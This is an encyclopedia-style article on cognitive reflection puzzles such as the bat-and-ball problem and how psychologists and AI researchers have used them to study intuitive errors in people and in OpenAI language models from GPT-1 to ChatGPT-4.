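# Cognitive psychology tests of fast, intuitive errors in language models

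## Two kinds of thinking and the puzzles that tell them apart

Tests of intuitive error are short puzzles from cognitive psychology, each with a wrong answer that tends to come to mind before the right one. Psychologists devised them to study people, but since the early 2020s researchers have also given them to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave the tempting wrong answer to all three of the best-known puzzles. The meaning of such a result depends partly on what the puzzles measure in people, which psychologists still debate.

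The puzzles draw on dual-process theory, the view that human thinking is of two kinds, a fast, automatic kind usually called System 1 and a slow, deliberate kind usually called System 2. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, gives the example of recognising your maths teacher as she walks into the classroom. This is System 1 thinking because it happens instantly, and being clever or motivated makes no difference. Finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places without a calculator takes System 2. Intuition doesn't supply the answer, 138.43, so you have to know a method and be willing to carry it out.

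In most versions of the theory, System 1 supplies an answer by default, and System 2 steps in only some of the time, because deliberation takes effort and people avoid effort. On this account, a typical reasoning error is an intuitive answer that the person didn't check. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, notes that the view has been prominent since the 1960s and that researchers now apply it to topics ranging from moral judgement to medical diagnosis.

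### The puzzles

To test whether people check their hunches, a psychologist needs a question that prompts a strong but wrong hunch. Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) has three such questions. In the most famous, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The question is what the ball costs.

Most people think of 10 cents. Call the price of the ball *x*. The bat then costs *x* + 1.00, and the two prices add up to the total:

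*x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10

2*x* = 0.10

*x* = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair would cost $1.20.

People who answer 10 cents are probably solving the equation 1.00 + *x* = 1.10, according to *From bias to sound intuiting* (Boissin, Caparos and colleagues, 2021). That equation would be correct if the bat cost $1.00, but it leaves out the words "more than the ball". For any total *T* and difference *D*, the same mistake gives *T* − *D*, while the correct answer is half of that. Researchers can therefore write new versions of the puzzle and know in advance which wrong number to look for. The wrong answer that a puzzle tempts people into giving is the intuitive error, and any other wrong answer is an atypical answer.

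In the second CRT puzzle, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and the question is how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets. The intuitive error is 100 minutes, which repeats the pattern of three matching numbers. Each machine makes one widget in five minutes regardless of how many machines are running, so the correct answer is five minutes. In the third puzzle, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover a lake, and the question is how long it takes to cover half the lake. The intuitive error is 24 days, which comes from halving 48. Because the patch doubles daily, it covers half the lake one day before it covers all of it, so the correct answer is 47 days.

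All three involve numbers, but a semantic illusion can prompt the same kind of error with words. It is a question with a false assumption that people tend to overlook. The standard example asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. People often answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's and the right answer is "none", or an objection to the question. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* reports that people make this mistake even when they know who sailed on the Ark, and that they also accept a question about what Louis Armstrong, the jazz musician, said when he stepped onto the moon.

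### From answers to processes

Someone may answer "10 cents" because they went with a hunch, are poor at algebra, misread the question, or thought about it for some time and still got it wrong. A researcher cannot tell which from the answer alone.

Frederick had some circumstantial evidence for the hunch. He collected scores from 3,428 people, most of them American students, who solved 1.24 of the three puzzles on average. A third solved none. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose students scored highest, fewer than half solved all three. The wrong answers clustered on 10, 100 and 24. In the margins of the test papers, some people had crossed out 10 cents next to 5 cents, but no one had done the reverse. People who got the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong also thought it was easier, guessing that 92% of people would solve it. Those who solved it guessed 62%, presumably because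 they had noticed a trap.

Response times support the distinction between fast and slow thinking less clearly. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, timed 391 British students. On the bat-and-ball puzzle, 259 gave the intuitive error, 117 were right and only 15 gave an atypical answer. The median time was 19 seconds for intuitive errors and 35 seconds for correct answers. On the other two puzzles, there was no reliable difference in time between intuitive errors and correct answers. Nineteen seconds is also rather long for a snap judgement, even allowing for reading and typing.

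Psychologists have therefore tried to keep people from using System 2 by setting a deadline or occupying their memory with a second task. In *Adieu Bias*, a study of French speakers, participants saw four dots in a three-by-three grid just before each problem and had to pick out the pattern again after answering. If a correct answer needs deliberation, it should become much rarer under such conditions. De Neys cites one of the largest tests of this, by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, in which such constraints lowered accuracy on a range of classic problems from 62% to 52%. That is a real effect, but a strict reading of the theory would predict a much larger one.

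In the two-response method, people first answer as fast as they can, usually under a deadline and while doing a memory task. They then see the same problem again and take as long as they like. Comparing the two answers distinguishes people who corrected an initial error from those who were right from the start. A related method compares each puzzle with a control version in which the intuitive answer is correct. People who make the intuitive error are often slower and less confident on the real puzzle than on the control, which suggests that they register the conflict even when they answer wrongly.

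None of this isolates System 1 cleanly. De Neys concedes that the theory doesn't specify how little time or how much memory load would make deliberation impossible, so a critic can always reply that participants deliberated a little. Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, makes a deeper objection to tasks that set two processes against each other, arguing that watching one process interfere with another reveals little about how the second works on its own.

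### Reflection or skill with numbers?

To reach 5 cents, you have to distrust 10 cents and then set up and solve the right equation. Psychologists disagree about which of these two steps a CRT score mostly reflects.

Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, used wrong answers to separate reflection from calculation. They measured reflection as the share of a person's answers that avoided the intuitive error, and calculation as the share of those answers that were correct. Someone who answers 7 cents to the bat-and-ball problem, for example, has avoided the intuitive answer but got the algebra wrong. In two studies, the first with 1,413 people, skill with numbers accounted for the link between CRT scores and good decisions, such as giving consistent estimates of risk, and reflection had no additional effect.

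Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, reached the opposite conclusion. The team included Frederick and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made the two systems famous, as well as Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel, who had argued in 2020 that the CRT was just a maths test. They gave 4,407 people eight CRT-style puzzles and eight ordinary maths questions of similar difficulty. Scores on the two sets were closely correlated (0.75). But the maths questions better predicted numeracy, while the puzzles better predicted everything else the team measured: beliefs about religion and the paranormal, choices about delay and risk, and especially performance on trick questions that needed little or no maths.

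The team then told participants which puzzles they had missed and let them try again. The average rose from 2.7 to 3.9 correct out of eight. Scores after this feedback were also more like those on a maths test, predicting numeracy better and performance on the trick questions worse. This is the stronger of the two studies because it had a larger sample and people on both sides of the argument agreed to its design, though its boldest claims rely on statistical corrections for measurement error. Weak arithmetic may still explain many of the errors, since people corrected fewer than a quarter of their wrong answers even after learning which ones they were.

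### Right answers that come at once

Many people who solve the bat-and-ball problem give the correct answer, 5 cents, on their first try. Bago and De Neys (2019) found this in the seven two-response studies of *The Smart System 1*, where people gave their first answer under a deadline and with their memory occupied. Psychologists call such quick correct answers logical intuitions. In the textbook account, solvers would instead think of 10 cents first, notice the mistake and work out 5. In *The smart intuitor*, Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys also found that cognitive capacity correlated more strongly with getting the first answer right (0.44) than with correcting a wrong one (0.22).

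It is still unclear how often people reach the right answer without reflection. Boissin and colleagues, from the same research group, note that correct first answers are rare overall, because most people get the puzzle wrong both times. Meyer and Frederick, who published 59 studies of the bat and ball in 2023, accept that some people solve it without reflection but doubt that most solvers do. Byrd's *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* reviews that work and adds figures from his own group's research, in which people talked aloud while solving the puzzles. Rates of correct answers without reflection ranged from about 20% to 80%, depending on the puzzle, with the bat and ball at the high end.

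Practice can also turn a slow answer into a fast one. In a preliminary test, Boissin and colleagues gave people the bat and ball problem, explained the solution in a few sentences, and then gave them a version about a banana and an apple. Accuracy rose from 21% to 68%. After a second explanation, people had at most 6.5 seconds to answer a third version about pens and pencils, and 54% of the answers were still right.

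More thought doesn't reliably remove the error either. Byrd reports that when Meyer and Frederick told people that 10 cents was wrong, nearly half of the online participants gave it again. A person can therefore reach 5 cents quickly or 10 cents slowly, so the answer is not a reliable sign of the kind of thinking behind it.

### What changes with a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the end, and feeds the lengthened text back in. The model therefore works partly from what it has already written, which matters a great deal for these tests.

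If a researcher asks for the price of the ball and allows only a number, the model has to get from the puzzle to "5" or "10" without writing any working. If it can first write that the bat costs *x* + 1.00, and then that 2*x* = 0.10, each line becomes input for the next, and the last step is easy. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer.

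A bare answer can be compared to System 1 and written steps to System 2, which is useful for designing experiments. A deadline in seconds means little to a program, but a researcher can forbid or request written steps, much as a psychologist sets or lifts a time limit. The comparison is limited, though. System 2 is slow in people because deliberation takes effort, which they would rather avoid, and nothing in the procedure just described involves that kind of effort.

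The other difficulty is contamination, which occurs when a test item, or a close copy, appears in a model's training text. The CRT is highly exposed to this problem. Byrd estimates that Frederick's paper and an earlier chapter containing the bat and ball have each gathered more than 5,000 citations, and discussions of the puzzle routinely print the answer. A model that outputs "5 cents" may simply be reproducing it. Psychologists have the same problem on a smaller scale. Boissin and colleagues excluded 19 of the 123 people in their preliminary test because they said they had seen the bat and ball before and also got it right. Researchers cannot screen a model by asking it whether a puzzle was in its training text. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, instead had assistants write new puzzles with the old structure.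 That rules out simple recall of the original wording, but a model could still have learned the general method from the many worked solutions in its training text, much as Boissin's participants learned it from a few sentences of explanation.

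## GPT-3 as a participant in psychology experiments

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) gave GPT-3 twelve well-known vignettes (short written scenarios followed by a question) and then four longer experiments. Newer models have replaced GPT-3, so its scores are now of historical interest, but the study is still instructive because GPT-3's answers looked intuitive in one part and deliberate in another.

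Binz and Schulz mostly used Davinci, the largest of four versions of GPT-3. For most tests they set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each token, to zero. At that setting it always picks the most probable token, so a given prompt should produce the same answer every time.

### Twelve classic vignettes

GPT-3 answered six of the twelve vignettes correctly. It got the other six wrong, each time making a common human mistake. Three of these mistakes were the intuitive errors on the three questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT).

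GPT-3 made another mistake on the Linda problem, which describes a bright, outspoken woman who cares about social justice and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, but people tend to choose it and so did GPT-3. Another problem asks which of two hospitals, one with 45 births a day and one with 15, will have more days when over 60% of the babies are boys. The smaller one will, because percentages vary more in small samples, but GPT-3 gave the usual wrong answer that the two would be about the same. Its sixth mistake was to choose the less informative of two medical tests.

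GPT-3 correctly answered some problems that most people get wrong. In the cab problem, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness, who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time, says that the cab in an accident was blue. When asked how likely it is that the cab was blue, people often neglect how rare blue cabs are. The witness would correctly report a blue cab in 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12 of cases and mistake a green cab for a blue one in 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17. The probability that the cab was blue is therefore 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17), or about 0.41, and GPT-3 answered 0.4.

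GPT-3 also solved the Wason card selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the participant must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct choice is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but most people choose A and 4. GPT-3's other four correct answers were to three problems about cause and effect and one about the best question to ask a boy who keeps arriving late for school.

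A person could have given any of the twelve answers. Binz and Schulz added a third option wherever a vignette had only a correct answer and a tempting one, so that this result was not guaranteed. Linda, for example, could also be a member of the National Rifle Association. Even so, the result is weak evidence of human-like thinking. Contamination could account for all twelve answers, because discussions of these puzzles often include the usual mistake as well as the solution. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models needs to extend beyond human biases*, a letter to the journal that published the study, Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023) pointed out that human-like answers might come from processes similar to ours or from repeating what people have written.

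### Small changes to the vignettes

Binz and Schulz then altered some of the vignettes. In one version of the cab problem, they asked for the probability that the cab was black. The green and blue cabs add up to 100%, but GPT-3 answered 20%, which appears in the vignette only as the witness's error rate.

For the card task, Binz and Schulz listed the same cards in the order 4, 7, A, K, and GPT-3 chose A and K. The rule makes no claim about consonants, so turning over the K is useless. Anyone who had worked out which cards could break the rule would choose the same two in any order. The wording of the prompt is another reason to suspect that GPT-3's earlier success was recall. In the version printed in the study's preprint (Binz and Schulz, 2022), each card has a number on one side and a coloured patch on the other. That description doesn't fit cards showing A and K, but GPT-3 still gave the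 textbook answer when the cards were in their usual order.

A third change made the bat cost $1.00 more "than the bat". Nothing can cost more than itself, so the puzzle had no answer, but GPT-3 still answered 10 cents.

The fourth was a new version of a problem about poisonous pills that GPT-3 had solved. In it, certain coloured objects made a box play a sound. GPT-3 answered that a green object alone would set off the box. When the next question wrongly implied that it would not, GPT-3 accepted this, contradicting its previous answer.

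These failures make it hard to argue that GPT-3 reached its original answers by thinking as people do. If a correct answer depends on the familiar wording, the model's training text explains it better than reasoning does. The same is true of the human-like mistakes. GPT-3 may have answered 10 cents because so many texts about the bat-and-ball problem mention it, rather than through anything like a hunch.

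Some of the altered vignettes are more convincing than others. Binz and Schulz describe the new mistakes as unlike human ones, but they report no human answers to the same questions. Many people who skip over "more than the ball" in the original puzzle might not notice a change to those words either. The black cab and the reordered cards are better evidence of a difference. Even so, Shiffrin and Mitchell (2023) point out in *Probing the psychology of AI models*, a commentary on the study, that human answers also depend on context, though perhaps not in the same ways.

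### Problems that GPT-3 had not seen

To reduce the risk of contamination, Binz and Schulz used experiments in which a computer program generates the prompts. In the first, GPT-3 chose between two gambles in each of more than 13,000 problems. It did better than chance but not quite as well as people, while the three smaller versions did no better than chance.

GPT-3 also showed three of six biases that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found in people. It favoured guaranteed outcomes over gambles worth slightly more on average. Its choices changed when the same problem was worded in terms of losses instead of gains. It gave more weight to the difference between two small probabilities, such as 1% and 2%, than to the same difference between larger ones.

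One of the three biases GPT-3 did not show was the reflection effect, which the paper describes backwards, as seeking risk with gains and avoiding it with losses. The standard definition, given by Kahneman and Tversky (1984) in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, is that people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. For example, they tend to prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but would rather take an 80% chance of losing $4,000 than a sure loss of $3,000. GPT-3 followed this pattern on that pair, with a 28% probability of choosing the gamble for the gain and 69% for the loss, according to the preprint. But Binz and Schulz did not find the effect across all the pairs they compared.

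In a "bandit" task, where the player learns by trial and error which of two options gives higher rewards, GPT-3 missed out on less reward through poor choices than people did. Unlike people, however, it did not explore the less familiar option more when it had more rounds left to use what it learned. In a causal task about substances in wine casks, GPT-3 made the same predictions whether the prompt described substance A as the cause of substance B or B as the cause of A, although the correct predictions differ.

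### The two-step task

The remaining experiment bears most directly on fast and slow thinking. Psychologists use the two-step task to distinguish habit from planning. Each round has four stages:

1. The player chooses a spaceship to planet X or planet Y.
2. The ship reaches the chosen planet with a probability of 0.7 and the other planet with a probability of 0.3.
3. The player chooses one of the two aliens on that planet to trade with.
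4. The alien hands over either treasure or junk. Each alien has its own probability of giving treasure, which changes slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

Suppose you choose the ship to X, end up on Y and receive treasure. A habitual learner repeats whatever brought a reward, so it takes the ship to X again. A planner takes into account that the treasure came from Y. The ship to Y reaches Y 70% of the time and the ship to X only 30%, so the planner switches to the ship to Y.

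If you had received junk on Y instead, the habitual learner would switch ships, while the planner would stay with the ship to X because it usually avoids Y. Psychologists call the habitual strategy model-free and the planning strategy model-based. The "model" here is the learner's knowledge of how the game works, not a language model.

| Previous round | Habitual learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
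| Usual planet, treasure | Tends to repeat | Tends to repeat |
| Usual planet, junk | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Unexpected planet, treasure | Tends to repeat | Tends to switch |
| Unexpected planet, junk | Tends to switch | Tends to repeat |

To tell which strategy a player is using, researchers look at how often the player chooses the same ship again after each kind of round. The total amount of treasure wouldn't reveal the strategy, because *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) showed that simulated players who plan collect no more treasure than those who rely on habit in the standard version of the task.

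Binz and Schulz ran the game 200 times, for 20 rounds each time. After receiving treasure, GPT-3 was less likely to choose the same ship again if the ship had landed on the unexpected planet than if it had landed on the usual one (p < 0.001). After receiving junk, GPT-3 was more likely to choose the same ship again if the ship had landed on the unexpected planet (p = 0.023). Both results fit model-based learning.

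They then told GPT-3 a different story with the same probabilities, in which it was a musician who travelled between mountains on a magic carpet and performed for genies in return for gold coins. The pattern after a reward appeared again (p < 0.001). The pattern after no reward went in the expected direction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.30). The evidence for planning is therefore solid for rewarded rounds but rather weak for the others.

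People usually show a mix of habit and planning in this task, which would make GPT-3 look more deliberate than people. But some of what looks like habit in people may be confusion about the instructions. *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women*, which used a similar magic-carpet story, cites earlier work in which people relied mainly on planning once the story explained all the rules.

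GPT-3 gave the intuitive answer to every CRT puzzle but behaved as if it planned ahead in the two-step task. In the preprint, Binz and Schulz called these findings "at odds" with each other and suggested that whether GPT-3 deliberates "might be more nuanced than initially thought". They left this comment out of the journal version.

One possible explanation is that deliberation means something different in each test. The CRT requires rejecting a tempting answer and working out another, while the two-step task requires combining the last result with the odds of reaching each planet. The role of training text also differs, since many texts connect the bat-and-ball problem with 10 cents, whereas the sequences of trips and rewards were new. Psychologists had been publishing explanations of the general strategy for the two-step task for years, but GPT-3 would still have had to apply it to a new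 sequence.

Binz and Schulz analysed GPT-3's choices, and choosing like a planner doesn't prove that the model deliberated by working through the odds step by step. But the result counts against describing GPT-3 as a System 1 thinker in general, because such a thinker should have behaved like a habitual learner.

### Can a language model be a participant?

Binz and Schulz treated GPT-3 as a participant because psychology experiments can distinguish between different ways of solving a task, while an ordinary benchmark only measures how often the answers are right. They asked whether researchers should treat a model as one participant or many, and left the question open. GPT-3 is a single program, but it learned to imitate the writing of many people. Its behaviour also depended on how a task was described. When Binz and Schulz presented the bandit task as a choice between investment funds instead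 of a casino game, GPT-3 became more inclined, in some versions, to stick with the option it had seen more often.

With the temperature at zero, GPT-3's 200 runs of the two-step task differed only in the chance events of the game. A low p-value therefore suggests that another 200 runs would give a similar result, but it is little evidence about other models or wordings. A good sample of 200 people, by contrast, supports conclusions about people who were not in the study. The magic-carpet story partly tested whether wording mattered, and one of the two effects was much weaker with it.

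Other researchers have treated separate runs of a model as separate people. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, runs of GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model, reproduced the original finding in three of eight psychology studies. Many Labs 2, a large replication project with human participants, reproduced four of the same eight. A difference of one study is too small to show whether repeated runs can stand in for a group of people.

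Shiffrin and Mitchell welcomed the use of psychological methods but noted that Binz and Schulz could not explain why GPT-3 succeeded on some tasks and failed on others. They considered this understandable, since behavioural scientists have run such experiments on people for more than a century and still have much to learn. They also doubted that GPT-3 used the explicit reasoning that some people use on the vignettes. People do such reasoning in working memory, where they briefly hold and manipulate information, and GPT-3 has no working memory. The conflicting results on the CRT and the two-step task support their main criticism, because Binz and Schulz found a pattern in each but did not identify the cause of either.

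In MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren’t people*, the computer scientist Natalie Shapira warns that current evaluation methods make models seem more capable than they are. According to the article, some researchers want to stop scoring machines on human tests altogether.

In *Machine Psychology* (2024), Hagendorff, Dasgupta and six colleagues, including Binz and Schulz, defend treating language models as participants in psychology experiments. They argue that behaviour is what users encounter and that outside researchers can study it even when a company keeps a model's inner workings secret. They also defend psychological vocabulary as a "thick description" that helps explain behaviour even if no specific part of the network corresponds to a given term, pointing out that we describe people in mental terms without being able to match each term to a set of brain cells.

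Hagendorff and colleagues attach strict conditions to their defence. An experiment needs controls that rule out other explanations for a behaviour, and a failure doesn't prove that an ability is missing, since people who can do arithmetic still make slips. They also criticise studies that reuse published wording or rely on a handful of prompts. The twelve vignettes have both faults. The two-step task comes closer to meeting these conditions because it produces new sequences and the two strategies predict different choices. *S1CogBench* (2026), a collection of 24 cognitive experiments for testing AI models, includes both the two-step task and the bandit task from the GPT-3 study.

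Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition*, accept experiments of this kind but object to some of the assumptions researchers bring to them. They regard psychology as a metaphor for studying language models and ask how much the metaphor requires us to assume. Task-based experiments, such as the GPT-3 study they cite, assume only that a system responds to inputs and has internal representations that researchers can probe under controlled conditions. Giving a model a personality questionnaire requires a much larger assumption, that the model's mind is organised like a human one. By this reasoning, researchers can legitimately give GPT-3 the bat-and-ball puzzle and record its answer of 10 cents, but calling that answer a hunch assumes a similarity to human thinking that the experiment was supposed to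 test.

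## How intuitive errors rose and fell across ten OpenAI models

GPT-3's three wrong answers on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) were weak evidence, because three puzzles are too few for statistical analysis and all of them were probably in its training text. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) addressed both problems in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* by giving 200 new questions to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, all since replaced by newer models. Intuitive errors became more common as the models grew, then fell sharply with ChatGPT.

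### The questions and the scoring

The set contained 50 puzzles modelled on each of the three CRT questions, plus 50 semantic illusions. The team generated the bat-and-ball and widget puzzles automatically, which produced some implausible prices, such as a pear that costs $100 more than a fridge. Freelancers who did not know the hypothesis wrote the lily-pad puzzles and the illusions.

The researchers sorted every answer by hand as correct, intuitive or atypical. In one puzzle, a colony of bats doubles daily and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. The correct answer is 59 days and the intuitive error is 30. One small model gave an atypical answer, "about 10 days". An accuracy score would count both errors the same, although people tend to make only the first.

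The team also recruited 500 people online, gave each four questions, and excluded 45 who admitted using a language model or other help. The remaining 455 solved 38% of the CRT puzzles, close to the 41% in Frederick's original sample, so the new puzzles were about as hard as the old ones.

### The rise and the fall

The smallest models mostly gave atypical answers. GPT-1, for example, answered one puzzle with "a lot". Two of the smaller versions of GPT-3, babbage and curie, got 15% right, but nearly all of their correct answers were to widget puzzles, which a model can solve by repeating the most frequent number in the question. Intuitive errors made up less than 5% of answers from babbage and the models smaller than it, 21% from curie, and between 70% and 90% from the three versions of davinci, the largest GPT-3 model.

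The table shows the CRT results of people and the two ChatGPT models for the last of those versions. The atypical column is the remainder.

| | Correct | Intuitive | Atypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

These averages combine very different results for the three types of puzzle. An August 2023 revision of the team's first preprint, *Machine intuition* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022), posted in December 2022, gives separate results for each type. GPT-3-davinci-003 made the intuitive error on all 50 bat-and-ball puzzles, while ChatGPT-3.5 solved all 50. But on the widget puzzles, ChatGPT-3.5 was right only 24% of the time and made the intuitive error 44% of the time, not far below its predecessor's 56%. The sharp fall in ChatGPT-3.5's intuitive errors therefore came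 from two of the three types, and only with ChatGPT-4 did errors fall sharply on all three.

Errors on the semantic illusions followed a similar pattern. GPT-3-davinci-003 accepted the false assumption in 72% of them and objected to it in 18%, while people accepted it in 64% and objected in 26%. ChatGPT-3.5 answered 74% correctly and ChatGPT-4 answered 88% correctly.

An illusion works as a test only if the respondent knows the relevant fact. One question asked which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid. Someone who answers "Gaudí" may have overlooked the mistake or may not know that the church is in Barcelona. So whenever a model gave the intuitive answer, Hagendorff and colleagues reset the model and asked about the fact separately, in this case where the church is. If the model got that wrong, they reclassified its first answer as atypical.

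This is a good control, but the paper describes it only for the models, so some of the human errors may reflect ignorance. The set also contained only faulty questions, so a model that objected to every question would have scored 100%. The results therefore cannot show whether higher-scoring models were better at spotting mistakes or just more inclined to object.

### Adding and removing written steps

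Hagendorff and colleagues compare generating each token to System 1, because it is automatic and runs in one direction. They compare a chain of thought to System 2, because the model can use its own text the way people use a notepad. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) applies the same comparison to the CRT, treating "10 cents" as the direct continuation of the question and "5 cents" as the result of a longer chain of thought.

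If the comparison holds, adding written steps should reduce intuitive errors and removing them should increase the errors again. To test the first prediction, the team added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to each puzzle given to GPT-3-davinci-003. This raised the share of answers with written steps from 0% to 100%. Correct answers rose from 5% to 28% and intuitive errors fell from 80% to 29%, but atypical answers rose from 15% to 43%. With written steps, the model usually avoided the tempting answer, but it made a different mistake more often than it solved the puzzle.

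The instruction also named a method as well as requesting deliberation. Accuracy rose most on the bat-and-ball puzzles, where algebra is the right method, from 0% to 42%. On the lily-pad puzzles, it rose only from 12% to 16%. In a June 2023 preprint, Hagendorff and Fabi had used the more neutral "Let's think step by step" on an earlier set of puzzles. The same model solved 18% of those and made the intuitive error on 71%.

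To test the second prediction, the team told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it. This eliminated the written steps that had appeared in 97% of ChatGPT-3.5's answers and about 85% of ChatGPT-4's. ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell from 95% to 88% (the paper gives the starting figure as 96% elsewhere), and its intuitive errors rose from 0% to 10%. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly.

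Without written steps, ChatGPT-3.5's average accuracy stayed steady, but its accuracy fell from 100% to 80% on the bat-and-ball puzzles and rose from 56% to 88% on the lily-pad puzzles. Answering a lily-pad puzzle directly requires only subtracting one from the total, while a written calculation offers many chances to make a mistake. These opposite effects fit poorly with the idea that written steps work as a general form of System 2.

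### Learning from solved examples

The third manipulation tried to improve GPT-3-davinci-003's immediate answers. Before each puzzle, the team showed the model up to 49 others of the same type with their solutions. How many it needed depended on how complicated the solution was:

| Puzzle type | Rule that gives the answer | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widgets | Repeat the time in the question | 2% | 92% after 2 |
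| Lily pads | Total time minus one | 12% | 92% after 7 |
| Bat and ball | (Total − difference) / 2 | 0% | 78% after 30 |

Hagendorff and colleagues describe this as the model developing better intuitions, as people may with practice. A plainer description is that the model picked up a formula from the examples. A model can go from almost no correct answers to mostly correct ones without writing out any steps or any change to the network.

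Examples also helped with the semantic illusions, with ten raising accuracy from 18% to over 64%. Adding the instruction "Think carefully and check the question for invalid assumptions" instead raised it to 54%. Hagendorff and Fabi had considered a similar improvement from examples especially impressive because the illusions are too varied for a specific rule. But one general rule covers them all, namely to object to the question. Ten examples of people objecting to questions would teach that rule fairly well, and the instruction to check for invalid assumptions nearly states it.

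### What the preprints add

The June 2023 preprint includes a rewording test that the published paper leaves out. Hagendorff and Fabi changed the misleading part of each CRT puzzle and gave the new versions to GPT-3-davinci-003. In one of the original bat-and-ball puzzles, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. In the new version, the food processor simply costs $40. The model answered 100% of the reworded bat-and-ball puzzles correctly. It also answered 86% of the widget puzzles correctly after they changed one number, and 98% of the lily-pad puzzles after they deleted the sentence about doubling.

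These scores show that the model could do the simple arithmetic, but not that it took account of the changed wording, because the correct answer to each new version was the same number as the intuitive error on the original. The rice cooker, for example, now does cost $160. A model that ignored "more than" would make the intuitive error on every original and solve every new version, as GPT-3-davinci-003 did with the bat-and-ball puzzles. This result is similar to its answer of 10 cents when Binz and Schulz made the bat cost more "than the bat".

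The preprint also covers models from outside OpenAI. Across all 200 questions, BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), made the intuitive error 56% of the time. LLaMA made it 63% of the time, though the version tested had only 7 billion parameters. Intuitive errors were therefore not limited to OpenAI's models, and model size alone does not predict them.

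Many figures differ between the preprint and the published paper. GPT-3-davinci-003's intuitive errors on the CRT fell from 87% to 80%, and ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 78% to 59%. Most of ChatGPT-3.5's drop came from the widget puzzles, where its accuracy fell from 78% to 24%. The researchers had replaced the puzzles between the two versions. One earlier puzzle was how long 5 cleaners take to clean 5 rooms if 2 cleaners take 2 hours to clean 2 rooms. Many of the later ones put the question first and go from a larger group to a smaller one, such as 40 men making 40 pies when 70 men take 70 minutes to make 70. OpenAI may also have updated the model. But if the rewording caused even half of the drop, ChatGPT-3.5's score depended heavily on how the researchers phrased the puzzles.

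The main claim changed as new models came out. In December 2022, Hagendorff and colleagues tested only GPT-3-davinci-003, which they called GPT-3.5, and described its "machine intuition" as very robust. They warned of subtle mistakes in courts, medicine and policing, and wrote that if engineers could not remove the tendency, people should expect machines to behave intuitively. According to the title of the June 2023 preprint, the errors had "disappeared in GPT-4". The published title says "disappeared in ChatGPT". This claim applies only to these puzzles, and *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) still found other biases in reasoning models.

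The first preprint took its human CRT figures from Frederick's paper and counted every wrong answer as intuitive, which put the human rate of intuitive answers at 59%. The published version improved the comparison by using the 455 new participants and sorting their answers into the same three categories as the models'.

### Why the errors fell

Written reasoning cannot fully explain the improvement, as Hagendorff and colleagues acknowledge. It is the most obvious explanation because ChatGPT wrote out its reasoning without being asked and GPT-3 did not, but both ChatGPT models still solved most of the puzzles when the team forbade it. Their scores also rose on the semantic illusions, where they usually did not write out steps. Size is an unlikely cause too, since OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by training GPT-3-davinci-003 further for conversation.

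Another candidate is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. The published paper says OpenAI began using the method with davinci-002 and suggests that an improved version may explain ChatGPT's success. However, Scale AI, which supplied the feedback, says in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* that davinci-003 was the first of the two to use it.

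The correction makes it possible to compare davinci-002 and davinci-003, the models just before and after OpenAI introduced reinforcement learning from human feedback. Between them, intuitive errors on the CRT fell only from about 87% to 80%, and correct answers rose from about 3% to 5%. The large drop in errors came one model later, so the method alone explains very little of the change on the CRT. It may have done more for the semantic illusions, where correct answers rose from 8% to 18%, and OpenAI's later training on whole conversations may have added to the effect.

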